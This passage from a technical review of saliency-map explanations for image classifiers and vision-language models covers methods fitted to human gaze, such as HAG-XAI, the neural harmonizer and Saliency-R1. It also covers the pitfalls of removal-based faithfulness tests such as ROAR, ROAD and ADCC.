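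Two designs from 2026 avoid this problem by building foveation into the network, though their main aims are efficiency and robustness. In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) train networks on pictures sampled the way the retina samples a scene, densely at the centre of gaze and sparsely towards the edges. In one experiment, the networks could take only as many samples from a 256×256 picture as a 64×64 picture has pixels. Moderate foveation gave better ImageNet accuracy than spreading those samples almost evenly. A map built by moving such a network's gaze would at least use the kind of views the network was trained on.

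Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, go further and let a ViT choose its own fixations. In every block, a small learned layer decides whether each token is processed or passed on unchanged. A penalty during training keeps the share of processed tokens near a set budget. With a 50% budget, the network reached 81.9% accuracy with about 35% less computation than a standard ViT of the same type, which reached 80.9%.

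The chosen tokens form a fixation map that is part of the computation, whereas FovEx reconstructs its fixations afterwards. If a block's map omits a token, that block's attention did not use it. But the map is only a partial explanation. The next block can still select a token that one block skipped. Each token also already contains information from its neighbours, because the network blends nearby patches at several scales. And the map shows where the network processed the image, which may include regions that counted against the final label or had no effect on it.

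## Maps and networks fitted to human attention data

FovEx imitates eye movements but doesn't use records of where people looked. Other researchers use such records as a training target. Some leave the network unchanged and train only the formula that turns its internal values into a saliency map. This can make the map more accurate only if the old formula missed something that people happen to look at. Others keep a standard formula and train the network until its map resembles the human records.

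### Fitting the map with HAG-XAI

HAG-XAI, from Liu and colleagues, is a version of Grad-CAM with adjustable parts. Instead of averaging the gradients over each feature map, it keeps the gradient at every position and multiplies it by the feature map's value there. Before multiplying, it rescales both quantities and blurs the gradients, and at the end it blurs the whole map:

$$S = G_{\text{final}} * \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \big(G_{\text{grad}} * \varphi_{\text{grad}}\big(\tfrac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}\big)\big)\odot \varphi_{\text{act}}(A^k)\Big)$$

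As before, $A^k$ is a feature map and $y$ the output under explanation. $G_{\text{grad}}$ and $G_{\text{final}}$ are bell-shaped blurring kernels, each with a trainable width and height. The scaling functions $\varphi_{\text{grad}}$ and $\varphi_{\text{act}}$ treat positive and negative values separately:

$$\varphi(t) = a^{+}\max(t,0) + a^{-}\min(t,0)$$

Each has its own pair of slopes, $a^+$ and $a^-$. With slopes of 1 and 0, the function discards negative values, and with slopes of 1 and −1, it makes them positive. The four slopes, two widths and two heights make eight parameters.

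Several of HAG-XAI's parameters have overlapping effects. Raising a kernel's height, or both slopes of a scaling function together, only makes the whole map stronger. Only the two kernel widths and the treatment of negative values relative to positive ones change the map's pattern. HAG-XAI can therefore add little that isn't already in the network's feature maps. For example, it can't highlight a dog's face unless the feature maps respond there or nearby.

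Training adjusts the parameters to increase the map's correlation with a human attention map and reduce the squared difference between the two. The objective does not measure how the network's prediction changes when a region is removed, so any gain in faithfulness would be a side effect.

Changing how negative gradients are treated can make a saliency map match human gaze better but reflect the model less faithfully. Suppose a cat sits beside a dog, and at the cat's position a feature map has a value of 2.0 and a gradient of −0.3 for the class "dog". The product is −0.6, which counts against the class, and the final ReLU removes it unless other feature maps outweigh it. If the negative slope is −1, the same cell contributes +0.6 and the cat is highlighted in the map for "dog". This makes the map more human-like, because people do look at the cat, but a viewer would take the cat as evidence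 for "dog". Liu and colleagues inspected the trained parameters and found that negative gradients consistently helped plausibility. In the object detectors they studied, training had turned the negative values positive.

### Results for classifiers

For classification, Liu and colleagues explained two CNNs, ResNet-50 and Xception, using 144 ImageNet photographs, eight from each of 18 classes such as ant, pizza and tennis ball. Both networks labelled about 90% of these pictures correctly. The gaze data came from an earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues with two tasks: naming the object aloud as quickly as possible, and typing an explanation of why the picture had its label, as if for someone without prior knowledge, such as a young child. Liu and colleagues fitted HAG-XAI on four fifths of the pictures and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until every picture had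 been used for testing.

The correlation with human maps rose in every case, to over 0.7 with gaze from the explanation task. Faithfulness fell slightly in most cases and improved only on the insertion score for Xception.

This result is unsurprising, because Liu and colleagues had already found that the human attention maps themselves did worse than Grad-CAM's maps on the deletion and insertion tests when treated as explanations of the network. Fitting a map to a less faithful target should make it less faithful. Gaze from the explanation task did better than gaze from the naming task, perhaps because people who have to justify a label look at more of the relevant evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that people and classifiers use partly different features.

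### Why object detection came out differently

The same method, HAG-XAI, improved both qualities for object detectors. Liu and colleagues trained two detectors, Yolo-v5s and Faster-RCNN, on driving scenes and recorded where people looked while searching such scenes for vehicles. They fitted HAG-XAI on 160 pictures with gaze data from 49 people and tested it on another 160 with gaze data from 27 people, possibly from the same pool. Its maps had a correlation above 0.7 with the human maps and were more faithful than those from the other methods, except on deletion for Faster-RCNN.

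Here the human attention maps had already done better than existing saliency methods in most comparisons, although the people knew nothing about the detectors. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that people and detectors rely on similar features, which existing methods miss, and that gaze data helps find a better way to combine the detector's gradients and feature maps.

For detectors, HAG-XAI has a third part besides the blurring and the scaling. This part evens out the contributions of large and small objects. Liu and colleagues ran an ablation in which they switched the parts on and off. They measure deletion by how much the detector's confidence drops, so a higher deletion score is better in their table.

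| Detector | Parts in use | Deletion ↑ | Insertion ↑ | Correlation with gaze ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolo-v5s | None | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.355 |
| Yolo-v5s | Blurring only | 0.561 | 0.081 | 0.668 |
| Yolo-v5s | All three | 0.566 | 0.084 | 0.691 |
| Faster-RCNN | None | 0.776 | 0.056 | 0.535 |
| Faster-RCNN | Blurring only | 0.669 | 0.132 | 0.640 |
| Faster-RCNN | All three | 0.670 | 0.129 | 0.720 |

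For Yolo-v5s, blurring alone accounts for about 95% of the gain on both faithfulness scores. The unblurred maps consisted of small fragments, so almost any sensible smoothing would probably have helped. Gaze data determined the width of the blur, but a researcher could choose it without an eye tracker by trying several widths and keeping the one with the best insertion score. For Faster-RCNN, adding the other two parts raised the correlation with gaze from 0.640 to 0.720 but barely changed faithfulness. Liu and colleagues distrust the deletion scores for this detector because its unsmoothed maps have a grid-like pattern that can distort the test.

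HAG-XAI's fitted parameters transferred to another dataset, MS-COCO. On 5,000 of its everyday photographs, HAG-XAI scored 0.756 on deletion and 0.133 on insertion, modestly better than the 0.741 and 0.109 scored by Grad-CAM, which uses no human data.

Across images, a map's similarity to gaze was also only weakly correlated with its faithfulness. Before any fitting, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 on Yolo-v5s and 0.09 on Faster-RCNN for insertion, and correlations indistinguishable from zero for deletion. Even a correlation of 0.18 means that similarity to gaze accounts for about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. When night, blur or glare degraded a scene, HAG-XAI's maps for Yolo-v5s became more human-like with no significant change in faithfulness.

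### Training the network with the neural harmonizer

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) explains why a researcher might change the network instead of the map. He had found that saliency maps helped people spot simple biases but were of little use for understanding models in harder cases. One possible reason was that the models' reasoning was too unlike a person's for people to understand it from any map.

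The idea of training on human attention was not new. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues had used maps from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that help a network to recognise the object, to guide a network's attention in 2019. CYBORG, by Boyd and colleagues (2021), blended human saliency into the training loss. The neural harmonizer, which Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, applies the idea to the gradient map and works with any network that allows gradients to flow through it. Its loss has three terms:

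$$\mathcal L = \lambda_1\sum_{i}\Big\lVert z\big(P_i(M)\big)^+ - z\big(P_i(H)\big)^+\Big\rVert_2 \;+\; \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first term compares the network's gradient map $M$ with the human map $H$. The second, cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The third penalizes large weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much the terms count relative to one another.

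$P_i$ shrinks and smooths a map to level $i$ of a pyramid, from full resolution down to a coarse thumbnail. Players mark pictures roughly, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalize the network for that imprecision. At the coarser levels, a gradient anywhere on the dog's face can match a click anywhere on it. The function $z$ subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences in overall strength. The superscript $+$ keeps only the values above the mean, so the loss compares the most important regions of each map.

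The earlier photograph of a dog on grass can serve as a small example, with one value per region and a single pyramid level. The human map's values are 0.8 for the face, 0.4 for the body, and 0 for the grass and the sky. The network's gradients, in the same order, are 2, 1, 5 and 0. After standardising and setting negative values to zero, the human map is (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and the network's is (0, 0, 1.60, 0), so the distance between them is 2.22. If training changes the gradients to 5, 2, 1 and 0, the network's map becomes (1.60, 0, 0, 0) and the distance falls to 0.32.

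Fel and colleagues trained three CNNs (VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0) and a ViT on ImageNet in this way. ClickMe covers fewer than 200,000 pictures, so for the rest of ImageNet they used only the other terms of the loss. They measured alignment as the rank correlation between the gradient map and the human map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (raw correlations of about 0.19 and 0.48), and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned, but its accuracy barely changed.

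The gain in alignment is expected, since training had optimised nearly the same quantity on other pictures. The gain in accuracy is more interesting, because forcing a network to give up useful shortcuts could easily have made it less accurate. But some of that gain may not come from the human maps. Fel and colleagues checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 reached only their published accuracy under the same training schedule without the human maps, but they report no such check for the ViT, which had the most striking result. Another useful test would be to train on ClickMe maps shuffled between pictures. If accuracy still rose, the benefit would come from restraining the gradients in general and not from people's knowledge of the objects.

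### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

A more basic objection comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Take any function of the image, $q(x)$, and add it to every class score. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradients don't:

$$\frac{e^{S_c+q}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}+q}} = \frac{e^{q}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{q}\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}} = P_c$$

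$$\nabla_x (S_c + q) = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x q$$

Because $q$ can be any function, its gradient can have any pattern. In the example of the dog on grass, suppose $q$ has a gradient of 3 on the face, 1 on the body, −4 on the grass and 0 on the sky. Adding $q$ to every class's score changes the gradients from (2, 1, 5, 0) to (5, 2, 1, 0), so the largest gradient is now on the face instead of the grass. The harmonizer's distance falls from 2.22 to 0.32, as before, but each class's probability stays the same.

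Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made a small modification of this kind to a real network, VGG19. Grad-CAM then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, although the predictions were identical. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. They also point out that ordinary training cannot correct such a shift, because the shift does not affect the training error. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different gradients before the softmax.

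The harmonizer makes training depend on $q$, because a suitable $q$ lowers the first term of the loss without raising the second. The network can produce such a $q$ without extra parts. Its last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of the same features, so adding the same set of weights to every class adds the same function to every score. The penalty on large weights discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The function also has to make the map more human-like on thousands of different pictures, which limits how much training could lower the first term through $q$ alone.

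All this applies if the harmonizer's gradient is that of the score before the softmax. Fel and colleagues define it as the gradient of the model's output, which could mean either the score or the probability. Using the loss would remove the problem, since its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} = -\nabla_x S_c + \sum_{c'} P_{c'}\,\nabla_x S_{c'}$$

and $\nabla_x q$ cancels because the probabilities add up to one. This has drawbacks of its own. When a network is very confident, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can swamp what remains. They also show that a tiny, rapid ripple added to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing its value.

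If gradients can take any form, it is odd that those of ordinary networks so often outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class. Formally, one can read each score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images. On this reading, the gradient of the dog score shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of dogs, rather than what distinguishes it from a wolf.

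They tested this by training copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One copy had an extra term that improved its implicit model of typical images, and another had a term that made that model worse. The first produced smoother gradient maps that matched the objects, and the second produced the noisiest maps. Yet the network with the clear maps was less accurate, at 72.2%, than the one with the noisy maps, at 74.9%.

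Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason not to trust a map just because it fits the object. Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that a map ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy the unmodified network kept. Gradient maps from the network with the better image model did better on this test than the unmodified network's own gradients, presumably because they contained cleaner information about where the object was. Those maps are therefore useful, but not for showing the computation that produced them.

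Human-like gradients don't require human data. Srinivas and Fleuret got clearer maps by penalising large gradients during training. Fel's thesis reports a similar result for networks whose output can change only gradually as the pixels change. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding the gradients of class scores, or using them only on networks with this kind of training.

### Do harmonized networks behave differently?

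The softmax shift doesn't change predictions, so a change in a harmonized network's predictions would show that training had changed more than the map. Fel and colleagues ran such a test on their networks and on 199 people. They converted 200 pictures of animals and vehicles to grey and hid all but part of each behind a scrambled background. The visible part grew outwards from the spot that players of another clicking game, Clicktionary, had judged most important, and covered between 1% and 100% of the important pixels. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether the picture showed an animal. For the networks, Fel and colleagues checked whether the top class out of 1,000 was an animal.

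This produced a curve for each observer, showing how accuracy rose as more of the important pixels became visible. The ordinary ViT needed more of these pixels than people did to reach the same accuracy. The harmonized ViT's curve was much closer to the human one, although its training had never used human decisions. In general, harmonized networks combined accuracy with human-like curves better than the other networks did.

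This is good evidence that harmonizing changes how networks classify, and the softmax shift cannot explain it. It is weaker evidence that the networks have stopped relying on shortcuts. The test shows them only the regions that people consider important, so it measures whether a network can recognize a dog from its face. A network that had learned to use both the face and the grass would still pass. Testing whether it still uses the grass would require hiding the face, keeping the background, and checking whether the harmonized network fails more often than the ordinary one.

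The alignment of a network's map with human maps also does not reliably predict how the network behaves on this test. Across the ordinary networks, human-like decisions correlated with alignment to ClickMe maps at 0.51 and with alignment to Clicktionary maps at 0.21, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. The correlations rose to 0.68 and 0.53 when Fel and colleagues included the harmonized networks.

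A second test uses adversarial attacks, which search for a small change to the pixels that makes a network give a different label. Linsley, Feng and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Fel and colleagues, attacked networks on 1,000 pictures and compared the changed pixels with ClickMe maps (*Adversarial Alignment*, 2023). Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps more closely than attacks on any other network. In one case, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the picture untouched. The changes to the pictures also had to be fairly large. They averaged 14.69 in size for a harmonized ResNet50, against 23.95 for one trained specifically to resist attacks, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures.

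An attack succeeds when one class's score overtakes another's, and adding the same function to every score doesn't change the difference between them. So the attacks, like the masked pictures, suggest that harmonizing changed the decision itself. But like input gradients, the attacks cover only small changes to the original picture, so the smallest successful attack may be on the face even in a network that still relies on the grass.

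In an independent study, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn simple rules about unfamiliar photographs. In one task, 91 people learned by trial and error which of two cartoon dinosaurs wanted each pictured object. The hidden rule might be that one dinosaur liked metal things. In another, 82 people chose between pairs of pictures to earn rewards. The researchers gave a simple learning algorithm the features from a network's second-to-last layer and checked how well its choices predicted people's choices. Harmonized networks did better at the tasks on average, but they did not consistently predict human choices better than comparable ordinary networks. These tasks concern which objects seem alike, and a network could become more human-like in where it finds evidence without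 becoming more human-like in how it judges similarity. Still, the result counts against the broader hope that human-like maps would bring human-like vision.

Attention rollout also suggests that harmonizing changes the network more narrowly than the gradient maps imply. Fel and colleagues computed rollout, which tracks how information moves between patches, for the ViT before and after harmonizing. Its correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary network and 0.38 for the harmonized one, even though the gradient map had changed dramatically. They infer that harmonizing affects how the network turns visual information into a decision, not where its attention goes. That fits the masked-image results, but rollout ignores the class and much of the computation, so it could have missed a real change.

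### Rewarding a vision-language model for its map

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond classifiers by training vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write out their reasoning before answering. The human data are boxes that people drew around the part of the picture needed to answer each question.

The saliency map comes from inside the model. To choose each word, a transformer computes a score for every candidate, called a logit, and part of this score is a sum of direct contributions from earlier tokens, including those that represent patches of the picture. Gong and colleagues add up the contributions from each patch and discard the negative ones. They then trace how information passes from the picture to the written reasoning and from there to the answer, by multiplying the two sets of attention weights. The reward is the share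 of the resulting map that lies inside the human box:

$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{box}} s_i}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}} s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value at position $i$. The reward includes up to one point for this, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. The model writes eight responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The harmonizer instead differentiates the map and changes the weights directly to improve it. Because the reward is for whole responses, training pushes the model less directly toward producing a good map by some internal trick.

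In the 7-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, supervised training followed by training with all three rewards raised the share of the map inside the box from 19.3% to 30.1%. The map's highest point fell inside the box in 38.6% of cases, up from 24.5%. A version trained with only the accuracy and format rewards reached 25.3% and 32.6%, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the map. The map reward also seemed to improve the answers. Average performance on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with it than without it, and using the map reward alone lowered performance by only 0.6% compared with using all three. The gains were uneven. For example, accuracy on questions about charts rose from 84.0% to 88.2%, but accuracy on the general benchmark MMBench fell from 82.8% to 81.8%.

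Gong and colleagues describe their aim as more faithful reasoning and measure it by the overlap between map and box. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that overlap measures plausibility.

Gong and colleagues also tested the map's faithfulness by removing and restoring parts of the picture, and it scored as well as or better than most alternatives. On captions for everyday photographs, removing the top 5% of pixels left a normalised score of 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next best method (lower is better). But that test used the original 3-billion-parameter model, before it was trained with a reward based on the map, and such training can make the map less accurate. The map counts only direct contributions, so it could miss information from outside the box that reaches the answer through intermediate tokens. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and cite earlier findings that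 indirect contributions are small, but those findings do not cover a model rewarded for keeping its direct contributions inside the box.

The softmax objection also applies here in principle, because a contribution that raises every candidate word's logit equally adds to the map without affecting which word the model writes. Subtracting the average over all candidates would remove it. Repeating the removal test on the trained model would be a more general check. If hiding the inside of the box damaged the answers more than it did before training, and hiding the outside damaged them less, the training would have changed what the model uses as well as what its map highlights.

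## Tests that remove parts of the image

Most of the faithfulness scores so far come from removal tests, which are appealing because they act on the network itself and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the map. But hiding a region both removes what it contained and gives the network a damaged picture. Wang and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell which of these caused a drop in the network's score.

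### Damaged pictures and retrained networks

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet (a small finch) a tenth at a time, starting with the pixels each map ranked highest. They tested three maps: one from Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, one from raw attention, and one made of random numbers. With each map, the ViT's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that. A score that averages the drop over all the steps was therefore high for all three maps. In larger experiments, random maps beat some published methods on scores of this kind.

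Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of such a drop comes from the damage. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network had not been trained on such pictures.

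Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It computes a saliency map for every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean colour. A new network is trained from scratch on the altered training set, and its accuracy is measured on the altered test set. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better map. They trained five networks for each setting and included two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking of pixels and an edge filter.

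Input gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal on all three datasets. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture, was no better than random. Squaring the 15 maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, did much better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

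The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as closer to a measure of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too.

The objection applies to an artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support retraining. Each data point has 16 features:

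$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features contain information about the label. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, an order they call the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until the 12 were gone, which they take to be the correct result.

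But the original model did use those 12 features. Its least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

which is almost never zero for the uninformative features. The model uses them to estimate the noise and subtract it, and removing them spoils the subtraction. A retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four features that remain. ROAR therefore correctly finds where the information about the label is, while the simpler test is right about what this particular model relied on.

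### What fills the gap

Painting over a black cat in the snow with black pixels leaves a cat-shaped silhouette, which can still reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this kind of leak is widespread in removal tests. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed areas, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's maps, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

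They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask of removed pixels $M$ and the filled-in picture $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side of the equation limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. A removal test is supposed to measure $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the information in the surviving pixels. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the shape of the holes, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ cancels it only if the holes are hard to see in the filled-in picture. With a single filler colour, a network can spot the holes easily, so almost all of $I(C;M)$ remains.

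This suggests another reading of Hooker and colleagues' result. Some methods may have done worse than random partly because their maps were related to the object. When a map follows the object's outline, removing the pixels it highlights leaves an object-shaped hole, and a retrained network can recover the class from that shape, whereas the shape of random holes carries no information about the class.

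Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each direct neighbour a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new pixel gets 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging.

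The filler changed which method won. Rong and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with three variants, removing the most important pixels first and retraining. The SmoothGrad variant came last with a fixed colour and first with the neighbour filler. Across all eight methods in the study, the new filler also made different versions of the test agree much better:

| Rankings compared | Correlation with fixed colour | Correlation with neighbour filler |
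|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with about 3,900 for ROAR. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the original network.

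*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), however, uses black pixels as filler and reports the same trends with blur, random noise and other fillers. It compares methods that differ a lot, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, while Rong and colleagues compared variants of just two methods. A filler is more likely to reverse a small difference between methods than a large one.

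If ROAD removes half of a lawn, it fills the gap with green from the other half, so a classifier that relies on the lawn's colour loses very little. FovEx's blur has the same problem. Better agreement between two versions of a test does not prove that either is right, because they can share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They processed finished maps without using the network or the data, which cannot add any information about the network, yet ROAR scores often improved. The improvement was associated with blurrier masks, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

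A likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered holes from neighbouring pixels more easily than it can fill in a whole patch, which is what a smooth map removes. This bias matters for human-inspired maps because nearly all of them are smooth. Song and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to the tests of FovEx and HAG-XAI, which did not involve retraining. Still, for a fair comparison, researchers should blur the rival maps to a similar width before attributing any advantage to the human-inspired part of the method.

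### Average drop and large maps

Deletion and insertion follow the network's confidence through a whole sequence of pictures, whereas average drop checks it only once, as *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) notes. The test multiplies the picture $x$ by the map $M$, whose values run from 0 to 1, and calculates the relative loss of confidence:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; f(x) - f(x\odot M)\big)}{f(x)}$$

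A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its average drop is zero, the best possible score. More generally, including irrelevant background in a map rarely worsens its score, which may have helped FovEx, whose maps highlight broad areas.

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this weakness with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives the same weight to every pixel except one. Fake-CAM gets almost perfect scores on average drop and on the share of images for which confidence rises, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025). According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), the same work also showed that insertion and deletion scores are easy to manipulate.

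Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, to make cheating harder. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities: one minus the average drop, one minus the map's complexity (the fraction of the picture it highlights), and the map's coherency. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map, which is computed from the picture after masking it with the first. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low, so an all-ones map, which has a complexity of 1, scores zero.

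A different trivial map still gets through. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, gave every pixel the value 0.5, apart from one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. This merely dims the picture, which most networks tolerate. If the dimming costs 10% of the confidence and the map is perfectly coherent, ADCC is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.9}+\frac{1}{0.5}+\frac{1}{1}} \approx 0.73$$

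On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, this map's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. It scored low on ROAD and on ARCC, a version of ADCC in which Domeniconi and colleagues replaced average drop with ROAD.

Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset to find out which score to trust, designed so that they could be fairly sure what a network uses. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for all six classes, so they gave no clue to the label, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. They then made maps with ten methods and checked how well each score tracked the maps' overlap with the shapes. ARCC tracked it best and average drop worst. Average drop also came last on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with removable parts, where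 ARCC and ROAD were about equal.

The result for average drop is convincing because it came last on both datasets. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less convincing. Many of the shapes are very small, which favours ARCC because it penalises large maps and ROAD does not. The networks may also have used only part of a shape, such as a triangle's corners. An accurate map would then overlap poorly with the whole triangle.

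ARCC responds to changes in a map's values that keep the pixels in the same order, while ROAD depends only on the order. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised a map's values to the power of 1/8, which keeps the order but pushes most values towards 1, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A viewer would also notice the change, because a compact hot spot would have spread over much of the picture.

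### Necessary and sufficient regions

Deletion and insertion can rank two maps in opposite orders even when the filler causes no trouble at all. Suppose a classifier gives "fire engine" a probability of 0.9 if it can see either the ladder or the red bodywork, and 0.1 if it can see neither. The road and the sky have no effect. Three maps rank the regions differently, and as in the earlier dog example, the mean confidence over the steps stands in for the area under the curve:

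| Order of importance in the map | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder, road, sky, bodywork | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Road, ladder, bodywork, sky | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Ladder, bodywork, road, sky | 0.42 | 0.74 |

The map that ranks the ladder first and the bodywork last does well on insertion but badly on deletion, like the earlier map that marked only one of two dogs. The map that ranks the road first, followed by both cues, does better than that map on deletion but worse on insertion. Only the map that ranks both cues first does well on both tests, and insertion cannot distinguish it from the map that ranks the bodywork last.

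Real methods can show the same split. Wu and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients scored best of the methods they tested when they removed the most important pixels first, and worst when they removed the least important first. The second test produces the same pictures as an insertion test with the same filler, in reverse order. Wu and colleagues treat the split as a defect of the scores. Some of it may be, since Rong and colleagues made the two removal orders agree much more by changing the filler. But Rong and colleagues also point out that a method might be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels, so perfect agreement may not be desirable.

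Retraining doesn't remove the problem. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR may show no drop in accuracy until every redundant cue is gone, so they test several levels of removal to see whether a sudden fall reveals the redundancy. They also tried the opposite experiment, retraining on only the pixels each method ranked most important. All the methods then scored within a narrow range. This makes sense because a random tenth of the pixels already gives 63.53% accuracy, so almost any selection is nearly sufficient.

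A good insertion score with a poor deletion score may mean that the map highlights one cue that is enough for the classification, but that the network can also use others. The two scores can therefore reflect the network as well as the map, and averaging them would hide this.

### Tests on vision transformers

Wu and colleagues designed their own score, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), to compare regions one at a time. It sorts the pixels by their map values into groups of equal size, usually ten. It then replaces one group with the picture's mean colour, records the drop in confidence, and restores the group before moving on to the next. Each picture is therefore only a tenth damaged. Writing $s_i$ for the sum of the map's values in group $i$, the score is

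$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

with a plus sign if removing the higher-ranked group $i$ lowers confidence at least as much as removing group $j$, and a minus sign otherwise. Suppose three groups have map totals of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The top two are in the wrong order, which costs 3 points, and the other two comparisons earn 5 and 2, so the score is 4/10. The largest possible score is 1, and a random map should score about 0.

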